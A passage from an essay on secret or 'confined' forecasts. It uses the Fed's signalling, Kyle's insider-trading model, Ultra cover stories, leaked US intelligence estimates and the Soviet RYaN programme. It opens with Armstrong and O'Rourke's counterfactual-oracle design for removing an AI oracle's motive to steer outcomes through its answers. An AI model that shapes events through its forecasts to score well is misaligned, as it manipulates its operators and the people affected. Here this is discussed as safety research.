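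Even when the design works perfectly, it removes only the oracle's motive to shape outcomes. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, the oracle's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that investors and customers saw. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise operators who always read the oracle's answers to ask questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They write that the worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely just because the oracle names it. Case B is such a question, because the best-scoring answer is 10% if the cabinet doesn't hear it and 95% if it does.

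If the government would not mobilise without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would answer 10% in Case B, and the cabinet would not mobilise. But if the risk without mobilisation were 30%, the oracle would answer 30%. The cabinet would then mobilise because 30% is above its threshold, and the risk would rise to 95%. This would happen even though the oracle had no motive to cause a war, its answer was true of the world without a forecast, and only the cabinet saw it.

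## What observers can infer from the operator's behaviour

When a minister who rarely lends to banks lends to one, its depositors may conclude that someone has warned him about it, even if they never see the warning. In Case B, the rival feared the troops themselves. The loan itself makes the bank safer, but depositors fear that the minister made it because he believes the bank is in trouble. A loan meant to save the bank can therefore cause it to fail if enough of them withdraw their money.

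### How much a loan gives away

Suppose an oracle privately assesses 100 banks and rates 20 as having a high risk of failure. The minister lends publicly to 90% of the high-risk banks and, for unrelated reasons, to 5% of the others. That makes 18 loans to high-risk banks and 4 to the rest. If a depositor knows these figures and sees her bank receive a loan, her estimate of the chance that the oracle rated it high-risk rises from 20% to about 82%, because 18 of the 22 banks with loans were rated high-risk.

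Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If H is a high forecast and A is the visible action, then

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

which here is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 0.82. The loan is strong evidence because the minister is 18 times as likely to lend after a high forecast as after a low one. Doing nothing is informative too. Only two of the 78 banks without a loan have a high forecast, so their depositors can relax.

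The depositor still doesn't know the minister's forecast. If he just chooses whether to lend, she can infer from a loan only that the forecast was probably high. She can infer more from the size of the loan if he lends more to banks in greater danger.

The minister can make his loans less informative by also lending to some banks that don't need the money. If he lends to 30% of the low-risk banks, he makes 24 extra loans, for a total of 42. Only 18 of the 42 go to high-risk banks, so a depositor who sees a bank get a loan now puts the chance that it has a high forecast at about 43%. If depositors withdraw only when they think a high forecast is more likely than not, the extra loans prevent a run.

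To do this, he has to make 20 extra loans to sound banks. He could also get the figure down to 43% by leaving the sound banks as they were and lending to only three of the 20 high-risk ones, but then 15 banks he would otherwise have helped would get no loan. To hide the forecasts completely, he would have to lend at the same rate whatever they were, which would make them useless to him. An operator whose actions are visible can't make full use of a forecast and also hide it completely.

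Cover also fails if nobody knows about it. Depositors who believe that the minister still lends to only 5% of sound banks will infer that any bank receiving a loan has an 82% chance of a high forecast, and may also start runs on the 24 sound banks. The minister would do better to announce a lending programme open to every bank.

A conditional forecast for the loan has to account for the depositors' reaction, just as the forecast for mobilising accounted for the rival's alarm. Suppose a bank that receives a loan has a 10% risk of failure if depositors stay calm and a 90% risk if they run. If the minister seldom lends to sound banks, depositors will take the loan as a sign of trouble and run, so the correct forecast is 90%. If he often lends to sound banks, they will stay calm and the correct forecast is 10%, even though the loan is the same. Forecasting the loan's effect therefore requires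 information about how the minister treats other banks and what depositors believe about that.

### Secret forecasts and public interest rates

The best-studied real case is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its staff forecast inflation and economic growth before each meeting on interest rates. The Fed withholds these forecasts for about five years, but the rate it then sets is public. In the usual account, higher rates discourage spending and so lower inflation. A private forecaster who sees an unexpected rate rise should therefore expect less inflation, unless she infers that the Fed's forecasts show higher inflation than her own.

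Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, used the Fed staff forecasts released by then to test whether this happens. They first asked whether the staff knew anything that commercial forecasters didn't. When the two disagreed about inflation, the outcome was on average close to the staff's figure. If the staff forecast 5% and a commercial firm forecast 4%, for instance, inflation tended to be about 5%. Someone who had both forecasts could have ignored the commercial one. Romer and Romer doubt that early access to data explains this, because the Fed sees most statistics only a few days before the public, yet its forecasts were better even many quarters ahead. They think the staff were better at interpreting the same information.

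They also tested whether rate decisions revealed any of this knowledge, using data from 1974 to 1979 and 1984 to 1991. When the Fed raised its target rate by one percentage point, the staff's inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above the commercial ones. The same rise was a much stronger signal about growth, implying that the staff's growth forecast was about 1.5 points higher for the current quarter and about one point higher for the next.

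Finally, Romer and Romer checked whether commercial forecasters responded. After the Fed raised rates by one point, these forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by between 0.1 and 0.2 points, although on the usual account they should have lowered them. The increase was roughly half of what the information revealed by the rate rise would have justified. The forecasters may have allowed for higher rates bringing inflation down, and may also have been unsure how to interpret the Fed's decision. To infer the staff's forecast from a rate rise, an observer has to compare old decisions with old forecasts, and Romer and Romer doubted that commercial firms took the trouble. Each official release of past forecasts would make that comparison easier.

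The published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), also concludes that rate decisions signal the Fed's information and that forecasters respond. The effect of any one decision was small, though, because the Fed usually moves rates by much less than a percentage point. On these estimates, a quarter-point rise would raise commercial inflation forecasts by about 0.04 percentage points. Many of the individual estimates were only marginally significant.

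Observers may have had less to infer from the Fed's behaviour after 1991. According to *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, the Fed's forecasting advantage shrank after that year, and between 1992 and 2001 it was limited to inflation over a very short horizon.

### Learning from the Fed or from the news

A forecaster who revises her forecast in the same month as a rate decision may be responding to something else. Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, tried to isolate the decision's effect by measuring how far interest-rate futures moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled announcement. Futures prices already reflected what traders knew beforehand, so the movement measures how much the Fed surprised them.

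In a revision of the paper that covers 120 announcements from 1995 to 2014, a surprise rise in interest rates of one percentage point was associated with private forecasters expecting about one point more growth over the next year. Economists would normally expect a decrease. Nakamura and Steinsson call this a "Fed information effect", meaning that people take higher rates as a sign that the Fed is optimistic. They also found that surprise rises tended to come when the staff's secret forecasts were for more growth than private forecasters expected, and that the gap tended to narrow afterwards, as it should if observers were inferring the secret forecast.

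If observers infer a forecast from the operator's actions, their response may help to fulfil it. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that people who become more optimistic about the economy may spend and invest more now. But they also note that much of what the Fed reveals would have come out anyway, so its announcement changes behaviour only by informing people earlier. The surprises they studied were also small, typically about a twentieth of a percentage point. And the Fed has issued statements with its decisions since 1994, so observers in the period studied were interpreting words as well as actions.

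Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, think the Fed and the forecasters were reacting to the same public news. The forecasts come from Blue Chip, which surveys about 50 forecasting teams in the first days of each month. The Fed's announcement comes on the 17th, on average. In between, the government publishes figures on employment, prices and retail sales. If the employment report is good, forecasters raise their growth forecasts and the Fed raises rates, and it can look as if the rate rise caused the higher forecasts. On this account, the Fed surprised traders because they had underestimated how strongly it would respond to news they had already seen.

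They tested this by adding measures of the news to the calculation.

| Announcements and method | Change in expected growth for a one-point surprise rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2014, ignoring other news | +0.92 points | 0.38 |
| 1990 to 2019, ignoring other news | +0.33 points | 0.30 |
| 1990 to 2019, allowing for other news | −0.59 points | 0.26 |

Once Bauer and Swanson allow for the news, a surprise rise lowers expected growth, as the usual account predicts. Including the news also increases the share of month-to-month variation in growth forecasts that their calculation explains, from about 1% to 42%.

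In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson also wrote to all 52 firms in the Blue Chip survey, and 36 replied. If the Fed raised rates unexpectedly, 18 said they would lower their growth forecasts, 13 would leave them alone, five said it would depend on other things, and none said they would raise them. Of the 34 who answered a question about the economic projections that Fed policymakers now publish, 24 said they didn't revise their own forecasts in response. Forecasters who don't respond to the Fed's published projections seem unlikely to work out its secret ones from interest rates. But these firms sell forecasts, and Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that they may be too proud of their own work to notice or admit what they take from others.

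The Fed's June 2003 meeting shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. According to the minutes, one reason for not cutting rates by half a point was that the public might think policymakers were more worried about the economy than they actually were. The Fed made a smaller cut than traders expected, and forecasters raised their growth forecasts that month, perhaps because they took the small cut as a sign of confidence. Bauer and Swanson instead attribute the higher forecasts to an economy that was already improving. They also find that share prices fell by 0.27% in the half-hour around the announcement, which would be odd if investors had taken it mainly as good news.

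Ricco and Savini (2025) object in *Decomposing Monetary Policy Surprises* that Bauer and Swanson's explanation requires traders to keep making the same mistake about the Fed without learning from it. Economists have found similar patterns in the euro area, Japan, Britain and South Africa, and it would be a strange coincidence if traders in all these places underestimated their central banks in the same way. Ricco and Savini also cite the survey of forecasters in support, since many firms revise their forecasts after announcements. That evidence seems weak, because the firms that named a direction all revised downwards after a rate rise.

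Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026), in *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak*, measured how interest-rate futures moved when the government published inflation and employment figures. Earlier public news predicted these movements too, even though the Fed had announced nothing and traders could learn nothing directly about how it responds to news. The news didn't consistently predict movements at randomly chosen times on the same days. They conclude, from findings they call preliminary, that learning about the Fed's behaviour is at best a partial explanation. This counts against Bauer and Swanson's account of why news predicts the surprises, but the original estimate still needs to account for the news, whatever the reason it matters.

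There is good evidence that the Fed's decisions have contained clues to its secret forecasts, but much weaker evidence that these clues have changed forecasters' minds. One plausible reason is that the decisions have revealed little that forecasters didn't already know. The Fed's staff work mostly from public figures, and several of the firms that Bauer and Swanson surveyed said that officials' speeches had told them what to expect well before each meeting. Martinez and Sinclair (2025) argue in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* that the policymakers' published projections are a key source of information beyond the rate decision. Observers would have more reason to study the actions of an operator who had a much better forecaster than anyone else's and explained nothing.

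### Traders who hide among other traders

A fund that buys a secret forecast of a company's profits can earn money from it only by trading, and its trades move the price. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), the economist Albert Kyle calculated how much such trades reveal. In the simplest version of his model, one trader knows what a share will be worth, while other people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. A dealer sees only the total of all the orders. He knows how an informed trader would behave, so he uses that total to estimate what the share will be worth and sets the price at his estimate.

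Suppose the dealer starts from a price of $100 and raises it by an amount λ for each share in the total order. If the share is really worth v and the informed trader orders x shares, her expected profit is

x × (v − 100 − λx)

Her profit is largest when x = (v − 100) / 2λ. Her order then moves the price by λx, half the distance from $100 to the true value. She stops there because buying more would raise the price of all her shares, which would cost her more than she would gain from the extra shares.

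For example, suppose the standard deviation is $10 for the dealer's uncertainty about the value and 1,000 shares for the other traders' combined orders. In equilibrium, λ is then half a cent. If the share is worth $110, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to $105 on average, and she expects to make $5,000. If she bought only 500, the average price would be $102.50, but her expected profit would fall to $3,750. If she bought 2,000, the average price would reach $110 and she would expect to make nothing.

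One round of trading reveals half of her private information, in the sense that it halves the variance of the dealer's estimate. A busier market doesn't change that. If the other traders' orders were four times as large, they would hide hers better, but she would buy four times as many shares and make four times as much money, and the price would still move halfway on average. If she can trade over many rounds in Kyle's model, she spreads out her orders, and by the end of trading the price reflects nearly everything she knew.

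Unlike the minister, a trader doesn't have to create her own cover, because other people would be trading anyway. Her trades can still change the outcome she has forecast. Suppose a fund learns in confidence that a company will probably fail, and sells its shares in the company. The lenders never see the forecast and may not know it exists, but the falling share price may frighten them into refusing the company credit. The company may then fail sooner, or fail when it would otherwise have survived.

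A prediction market makes this kind of inference easier, because the price refers to a single event. For example, a contract might pay $1 if one country attacks another before the end of the month. If it trades at five cents, the implied chance of an attack is about 5%. An official who knows that his government is planning a secret raid then places a large bet from a new account. If such bets appear in half of the months with a raid and in 5% of the months without one, anyone who sees the bet should raise the chance of an attack from 5% to about 34%, and the target country might move its air defences. This can happen even though the government itself has done nothing visible, so the operator needs to worry about what everyone who knows the secret might do for their own profit. This official is betting on a plan rather than a forecast, but a minister's aide could bet on a confidential forecast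 of a bank failure in the same way.

### Cover stories for decrypted messages

In wartime, an enemy who works out why his opponent acted can use that knowledge against him. During the Second World War, the British called the intelligence they got from decrypted enemy messages Ultra. Commanders were not to act on it unless the enemy could plausibly attribute their success to something else. When decrypted messages gave the route of a convoy in the Mediterranean, for instance, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft over it. The ships' crews would see the aircraft and blame it for the attack that followed.

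This kind of cover is easier to provide than the minister's. He had to lend to sound banks, whereas the British only had to supply a second explanation for an attack they already wanted to make. Suppose the enemy initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the British are reading his messages. He expects them to attack a given convoy 90% of the time if they are, and to find and attack it only 10% of the time if they aren't. An attack without warning then raises his suspicion to 50%. But if an aircraft has flown over the convoy first, and he thinks an attack follows such a sighting 60% of the time even when his messages are secure, the same attack raises his suspicion only to about 14%.

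The cover becomes less convincing with repeated use. If aircraft find eight convoys in a row and an attack follows every time, the enemy's suspicion rises to about 74% by the same reasoning. The enemy might also begin to wonder why the aircraft always search in the right place. To prevent that, the British would again have to act needlessly, by sending aircraft where there were no convoys, or forgo action, by letting some convoys through.

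Observers don't always draw the conclusion that the evidence supports. German naval staff investigated suspicious losses at sea more than once and decided that their Enigma cipher was secure. An operator can't count on an enemy making this mistake, and he may not find out that the enemy has seen through his cover until the enemy changes codes or plans.

Ultra mostly provided intelligence about the present, such as where units were and what orders they had received, rather than forecasts. A convoy's timetable comes close to a forecast, since it gives the ships' future positions, but the British had read it in the enemy's own plans. The use of a forecast may be easier to disguise. An attack on a ship in the open sea needs an explanation, whereas a government that calls up its reserves during a crisis can say it was only being careful, and its rival may well believe it.

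## Classified intelligence estimates: use, leaks and release

A navy can only guess from its losses what the enemy has read, but a leak or an official release gives it the forecast itself. The American government's National Intelligence Estimates are among the best-documented secret forecasts, because newspapers have reported some of them and the government has published others. An estimate is a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies about a foreign situation and how it is likely to develop. The National Intelligence Council's *From “National Communism” to National Collapse* (2006) collects 34 estimates and related papers on Yugoslavia, written for the most senior policymakers and in many cases for the President.

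*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) describes how the agencies produce an intelligence estimate. A senior policymaker, Congress or the National Intelligence Council itself requests it. An analyst, often from the CIA, writes a draft, and representatives of the agencies then review it line by line.

An estimate resembles a confined forecast because its readers can act on it, while the foreigners it concerns are not supposed to see it. But the resemblance is loose. The oracle of the earlier examples gives a number, whereas an estimate mostly uses words such as "probably" and "unlikely". An estimate also has many authors. According to the introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), agencies have a right to record their dissent, and a typical estimate is meant to convey the full range of possibilities even if it favours one. Nobody pays the authors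 by a scoring rule, so they lack the particular motive that a reward for accuracy gives a machine. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of the office that Kent ran at the CIA, concludes that the office's estimates were often wrong.

The most important difference is that many of the examples assumed an operator who follows the forecast, while real policymakers often ignore estimates. When they do, the estimate has little influence for secrecy to limit.

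### Do estimates change policy?

Sherman Kent, a historian, ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. In a 1968 essay on estimates and influence, he called intelligence only one of "a score of forces at work" on policy, alongside lobbies, budgets and public opinion. He thought estimators should aim to be relevant and credible, and let any influence follow from that. Policymakers might still disregard their estimates, but he thought they should feel "thoroughly uncomfortable" about doing so.

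Kent imagined an estimate reaching several kinds of official. Mr A already agrees with it and considers it unnecessary. Mr B attacks it because it undermines a policy he has been championing. Mr C knows little about the subject but has to take part in the decision, and he finds the estimate useful. Kent observed that the President is often a Mr C, so an estimate can influence the President's decision even if it doesn't change most readers' minds.

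Paul Pillar, who worked for nearly three decades at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, is more sceptical. In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy*, he treats the belief that intelligence drives major national security decisions as a myth. *Intelligence cannot conquer stupidity*, an article in The American Conservative, likewise argues that leaders choose between war and peace based on their own strategic sense, their reading of history and domestic politics. The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin's explanation is that policymakers assess the situation for themselves, so analysis is redundant when it matches their view, and when it doesn't, they prefer their own interpretation.

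The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons is a strong example for the sceptics. It wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and supporters of the war used it to justify the invasion. But *An invisible agency produces security intelligence*, by two writers who opposed the war, argues that the estimate did not affect policy because the administration had decided on war long before.

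The agencies had also given a warning that weighed against invading. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Pillar as writing that they thought Saddam was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. This is a conditional forecast in words, and it linked invasion to a higher risk. The government went on to invade, so an operator can have the right kind of forecast and not use it.

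Others think estimates matter more. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* quotes Senator Frank Church, one of the fiercest critics of the intelligence agencies, who in 1975 called estimates the building blocks of national security policy. The two views are partly compatible, because a forecast can influence a decision without being the main reason for it. Suppose a president is 60% likely to order an air strike before reading an estimate and 50% likely afterwards. Historians might fairly conclude that political considerations determined the decision, but the estimate would still have lowered the chance of a strike by ten percentage points.

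An estimate can also influence events by reassuring people. In September 1962 Kent's office argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. The missiles were found only because John McCone, the head of the CIA, ignored his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights over the island. If he had believed the estimate, the government might not have found the missiles until later. The estimate would then have prevented a search, an effect that is hard for historians to notice.

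### Yugoslavia, 1990

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (18 October 1990) was unusually blunt. It forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two, and that economic reform would not prevent this. It also predicted a long armed uprising by Albanians in Kosovo and bitter violence between communities, but described a full-scale war between the republics as unlikely.

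The first draft had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author thought the Yugoslavs would muddle through because the army and others would not allow a collapse. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer in charge, had visited Belgrade while the draft was in progress. He found this argument unpersuasive and gave the job to someone else. Six organisations then took part in the final version, and none recorded a dissent. One official's judgment therefore strongly influenced a forecast that looked like six organisations agreeing independently.

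The main forecast was right. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and the federation was gone by the following spring. Treverton and Miles identify two connected mistakes. The uprising in Kosovo didn't happen when the agencies expected, so Serbian forces were less tied down there than the estimate assumed, and organised war began sooner elsewhere.

The estimate stayed out of the newspapers for 41 days, until the New York Times published its main conclusions in late November in an article by David Binder. According to the headline, which Binder (2006) reproduces in *Estimating Yugoslavia*, a CIA paper predicted a breakup in 18 months and a likely civil war. The estimate had actually given periods of one year and two years, and had described organised civil war between the republics as a danger but an unlikely one. Newspaper readers therefore got a more alarming forecast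 about civil war than the President's advisers did.

Accounts differ on how the newspaper got the story. Treverton and Miles write that the estimate leaked, but Binder says this is untrue and that he never saw the estimate until a conference in 2006. Both could be right if an official described the estimate to him without handing it over, which might also explain the differences between the story and the estimate. A leak may therefore give outsiders a different forecast from the one the operator read. In Case B, a conditional forecast of a 10% risk of war without mobilisation and 95% with it might reach the rival as "a 95% risk of war".

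According to Binder, the article caused a sensation in Europe but not in the United States. American diplomats had privately warned European governments in 1990 that Yugoslavia was in trouble, and Warren Zimmermann, the ambassador in Belgrade, recalled that the Europeans answered "with a yawn". Publication gave the warning a different status, and Stephen Rosenfeld of the Washington Post contrasted ordinary newspaper talk with "a formal verdict by a great power's intelligence service".

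Such a forecast might have helped cause the breakup if Slovenes and Croats took it to mean that Washington had given up on Yugoslavia. Slovenes voted for independence less than four weeks after the article appeared. But the estimate lists steps towards secession that the two republics had already taken, including declarations of sovereignty and plans for their own military forces. Neither Binder nor Treverton and Miles give any evidence that the leak hastened the breakup.

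Zimmermann feared a self-fulfilling prophecy of another kind. The estimate stated that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity, and he worried that this "might take the heart out of American efforts" to prevent the worst. The danger he described came from what American officials would do after reading the secret version, so it didn't depend on the leak.

The statement that worried him was a forecast about the operator's own power, because it meant that Yugoslavia would break up whatever Washington did. If officials believe such a forecast, they don't try to change the outcome, so no one learns whether they could have. The same evidence is missing when a government rejects a single action, but here one sentence implied that nearly every action would fail.

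Some officials would have preferred a more conditional forecast. James Dobbins, then at the State Department, wanted the estimate to show "pressure points" where American action might help. Robert Hutchings, of the National Security Council staff, wanted scenarios for managing the dissolution. Van Heuven replied that the agencies would probably not have agreed unanimously on an estimate with these additions. They could agree more easily on what would happen than on what would happen under each policy. The theory leaves out this practical obstacle to conditional forecasts.

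The estimate's pessimism may have contributed to American inaction, but the officials whom Treverton and Miles interviewed or quote had plenty of other reasons. Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. European governments regarded Yugoslavia as their own problem and urged Washington to wait until after the Serbian elections in December. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, didn't consider the region strategically vital. Two of the most senior readers, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, had served in Belgrade and had firm views of their own. David Gompert, who was responsible for Europe on the National Security Council staff, was a good example of Kent's Mr A: he said the estimate "basically confirmed what I already knew".

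The declared policy didn't change either. Washington continued to support a united Yugoslavia in public for months after its own agencies had forecast that the country would soon cease to exist. In June 1991 Secretary of State James Baker went to Belgrade and said the United States would not recognise Slovenia's planned declaration of independence.

The government published the text in 2006, when Yugoslavia no longer existed but the future of Kosovo was still unsettled. In his introduction to the National Intelligence Council's collection, van Heuven recommends it to officials then trying to shape the future of the Balkans. There is no sign that it changed what any of them did, but an old forecast can affect events if the dispute it describes is unresolved. A release also lets foreign governments study how the forecaster works. The collection's 34 documents cover 42 years, and anyone can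 compare them with what happened to see which signs American analysts noticed or missed. The same kind of comparison helps people interpret the Federal Reserve's interest rates.

### Iran, 2007

The US government published the main findings of its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme partly because the President expected them to leak. The first key judgment, made with high confidence, was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined that programme as work on weapon design and secret work on uranium. Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which could eventually supply material for a bomb, was continuing. In 2005, US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

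Much of the estimate was therefore about the past and present, but it also contained forecasts, including that Iran would probably be technically able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

Weeks before the release, Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had adopted a policy of not publishing key judgments. He said he didn't want analysts to write with a public debate in mind. The government nevertheless released this estimate's key judgments on 3 December. McConnell's deputy, Donald Kerr, said the agencies had made many public statements based on the 2005 view and now had to correct the record. George W. Bush gave another reason in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010). He found the conclusion so surprising that he was certain it would leak, and he preferred to publish it so that the news stories would start from the facts.

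His expectation was reasonable. If 100 people read a secret document and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that it leaks is about 63%. An oracle's answer is much less likely to leak if only one person reads it, but that person can seldom carry out a large policy without explaining it to others.

Bush wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He already had doubts about attacking Iran, including whether an attack would work and what it would do to Iraq. But once the findings were public, he didn't see how he could explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme.

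In the earlier example of a leak, the forecast changed the outcome by altering the rival's behaviour. Here the forecast put pressure on the operator through his own public. If the findings had stayed secret, Bush could have read them, disagreed and ordered an attack without having to answer them. Publishing them made them harder to ignore. It is unclear how much this mattered, because Bush doesn't claim that he would otherwise have attacked. He also complained that support for new sanctions faded, but the United Nations Security Council approved further sanctions the following March.

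The case also suggests how publication can affect what analysts write. The key judgments were meant for officials who already knew that enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb, but many in the public took them to mean that the danger had passed. In February 2008 McConnell told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he would have worded them differently in hindsight, to make clear that the halted work was perhaps the least significant part of the programme. Analysts who expect publication can make such changes beforehand, and the changes may be improvements.

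An estimator might also slant a forecast deliberately. Kent described one who takes a "clandestine peep ahead" at where his argument is leading, then goes back and adjusts it if the conclusion would damage his career or help a policy he opposes. Kent was writing about secret documents, so the temptation exists even without a leak. An estimator who expects publication also has voters, journalists and foreign governments in mind. The prospect of disclosure can therefore alter even a forecast that never gets out.

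Bush wondered whether the agencies had underestimated the danger from Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake about Iraq, but he offered no proof. The government had, however, published parts of the Iraq estimate after the invasion, and everyone who worked on the Iran estimate knew how badly those judgments had fared. Releasing an estimate too late to affect one decision could still make analysts more cautious in their next forecast.

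### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American government deliberately disclosed intelligence about Russia's plans. In November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow and told Russian leaders that Washington knew about their preparations. In early December the Washington Post reported on an unclassified intelligence document, illustrated with satellite photographs, which suggested that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. In January and February American officials announced that Russia was planning to stage a pretext for war, possibly with a fake video of a Ukrainian attack.

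On 17 February 2022 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council how he expected Russia to invade Ukraine. He hoped the forecast would help prevent the invasion, and said the United States would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong. Russia invaded a week later.

One plausible reason for the failure is that Vladimir Putin learned little from the forecast about his own plans. He could learn that the Americans knew them too, but that mattered only if their knowledge would make the invasion less likely to succeed or more expensive. Ukraine and its allies could use the warning to prepare, but President Biden had said publicly in December that he would not send American troops to fight there. Publishing a forecast can't prevent an event if the people it persuades can't stop the event or choose not to.

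American officials, including Burns, have argued that the warnings also made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war and helped to unite the allies. Both claims are plausible, but the officials were judging their own policy, and an invasion on that scale would have done much to unite the allies without any warnings. Some allied governments doubted the forecast until the invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by invading.

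Publicity also harmed the country it was supposed to help. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. Investors and depositors who heard the forecast could act on it at once, whether or not Russia attacked. Telling only the Ukrainian government would have avoided that harm, but it would have left ordinary Ukrainians less able to prepare and given Russia more freedom to invent a pretext.

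### The Soviet search for signs of attack

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders' secret expectation of a US nuclear attack affected the evidence they received. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced a joint operation with military intelligence to look for signs of a surprise attack, called RYaN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

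Much of what historians know about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He copied Moscow's instructions to his office and later published many of them with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). In February 1983 Moscow told officers in London to watch for signs such as unusual activity at government buildings at night and increased purchases of blood from donors. It also wanted them to monitor the price paid for blood, although British donors gave it free.

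According to Gordievsky, he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

These invented figures show how this could mislead a careful reader. Suppose Moscow initially puts the chance that the West is preparing an attack at 5%, and that officers would report suspicious activity 90% of the time if it were. If Moscow thinks they would send such a report only 10% of the time when no attack was being prepared, a report raises its estimate to about 32%. But if the officers are under so much pressure to find something that they would send one 80% of the time anyway, the estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. Moscow's mistake would be to forget that its own instructions had produced the report. Police who judge a crime forecast by their own patrols' records can make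 a similar mistake.

The KGB also had a computer program that compared Soviet power with American power, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report (declassified in 2015) by the outside advisers on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The program combined about 40,000 pieces of data and scored Soviet power against an American score fixed at 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. If this account is right, Soviet leaders were receiving a confined forecast in nearly the sense used here, and it could have encouraged them to strike before their position got worse.

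Whether RYaN brought the world close to war is disputed. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Board reported that Soviet forces responded with unusual measures, including putting nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

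In a secret estimate of May 1984, American analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war with the United States, and that much of their alarm was propaganda. The Board criticised this estimate for being too confident. The historian Simon Miles sides more with the analysts. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly.

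The leak in this case may have made war less likely. The British learned from Gordievsky's reports that Moscow might sincerely fear an attack, and they passed this on to the Americans. A week after the exercise ended, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it. It isn't clear how much of Reagan's view came from Gordievsky. But when a government secretly expects an attack that its rival isn't planning, the rival can correct the mistake only if it learns of it.

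Miles's evidence makes it hard to accept that RYaN nearly caused a nuclear war that November, but it doesn't refute Gordievsky's account of the feedback. The February 1983 instructions show what Moscow told its London officers to look for, even if the system meant to turn their reports into a warning was still unfinished.

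## When others know that a secret forecaster exists

Even if no forecast leaks, a rival may change its plans because it knows or suspects that the other government has a forecaster. This is the existence effect, a change in other people's behaviour that would be the same whatever the forecaster's answers were. It can happen before anyone has asked the forecaster a question.

Swapping the page on the cabinet's desk would not reveal this effect, because the rival would behave the same way with either page. To isolate it, a government would have to remove the forecaster and keep the belief in it. Suppose it builds a guarded computer hall, announces that a forecaster runs there, and leaves the machines switched off. Anything rivals do differently because of the hall is an existence effect. Let E be 1 if others believe in the forecaster and 0 if they don't. The effect on the probability of an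 event is then

P(Y = 1 | do(E = 1), do(F)) − P(Y = 1 | do(E = 0), do(F))

with the same forecast F in both terms. The performative effect, by contrast, comes from changing F while E stays the same.

### Deterrence before any forecast

Suppose a rival gains 10 if a surprise attack succeeds, loses 10 if it fails, and gets 0 if it does nothing. With a 70% chance of success, attacking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the rival would attack. Then the government acquires a forecaster that foils most surprise attacks. The chance of success falls to 20%, and the expected value falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. A rival who knows this drops the plan before the forecaster has predicted anything about it.

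The result depends on what the rival knows. In every row below, the forecaster works and the true chance of success is 20%.

| What the rival knows | Its estimate of success | Expected value as it sees it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the forecaster | 70% | +4 | Attacks |
| The forecaster exists and has perhaps a 30% chance of working | 55% | +1 | Attacks |
| The forecaster exists and has perhaps a 50% chance of working | 45% | −1 | Doesn't attack |
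| The forecaster works and the government acts on its warnings | 20% | −6 | Doesn't attack |

If the forecaster is completely secret, the government gets a war that it will probably win. If it would rather avoid war, it should reveal that the forecaster exists but keep the forecasts secret. In this example, the rival gives up once it thinks the forecaster has more than a 40% chance of working.

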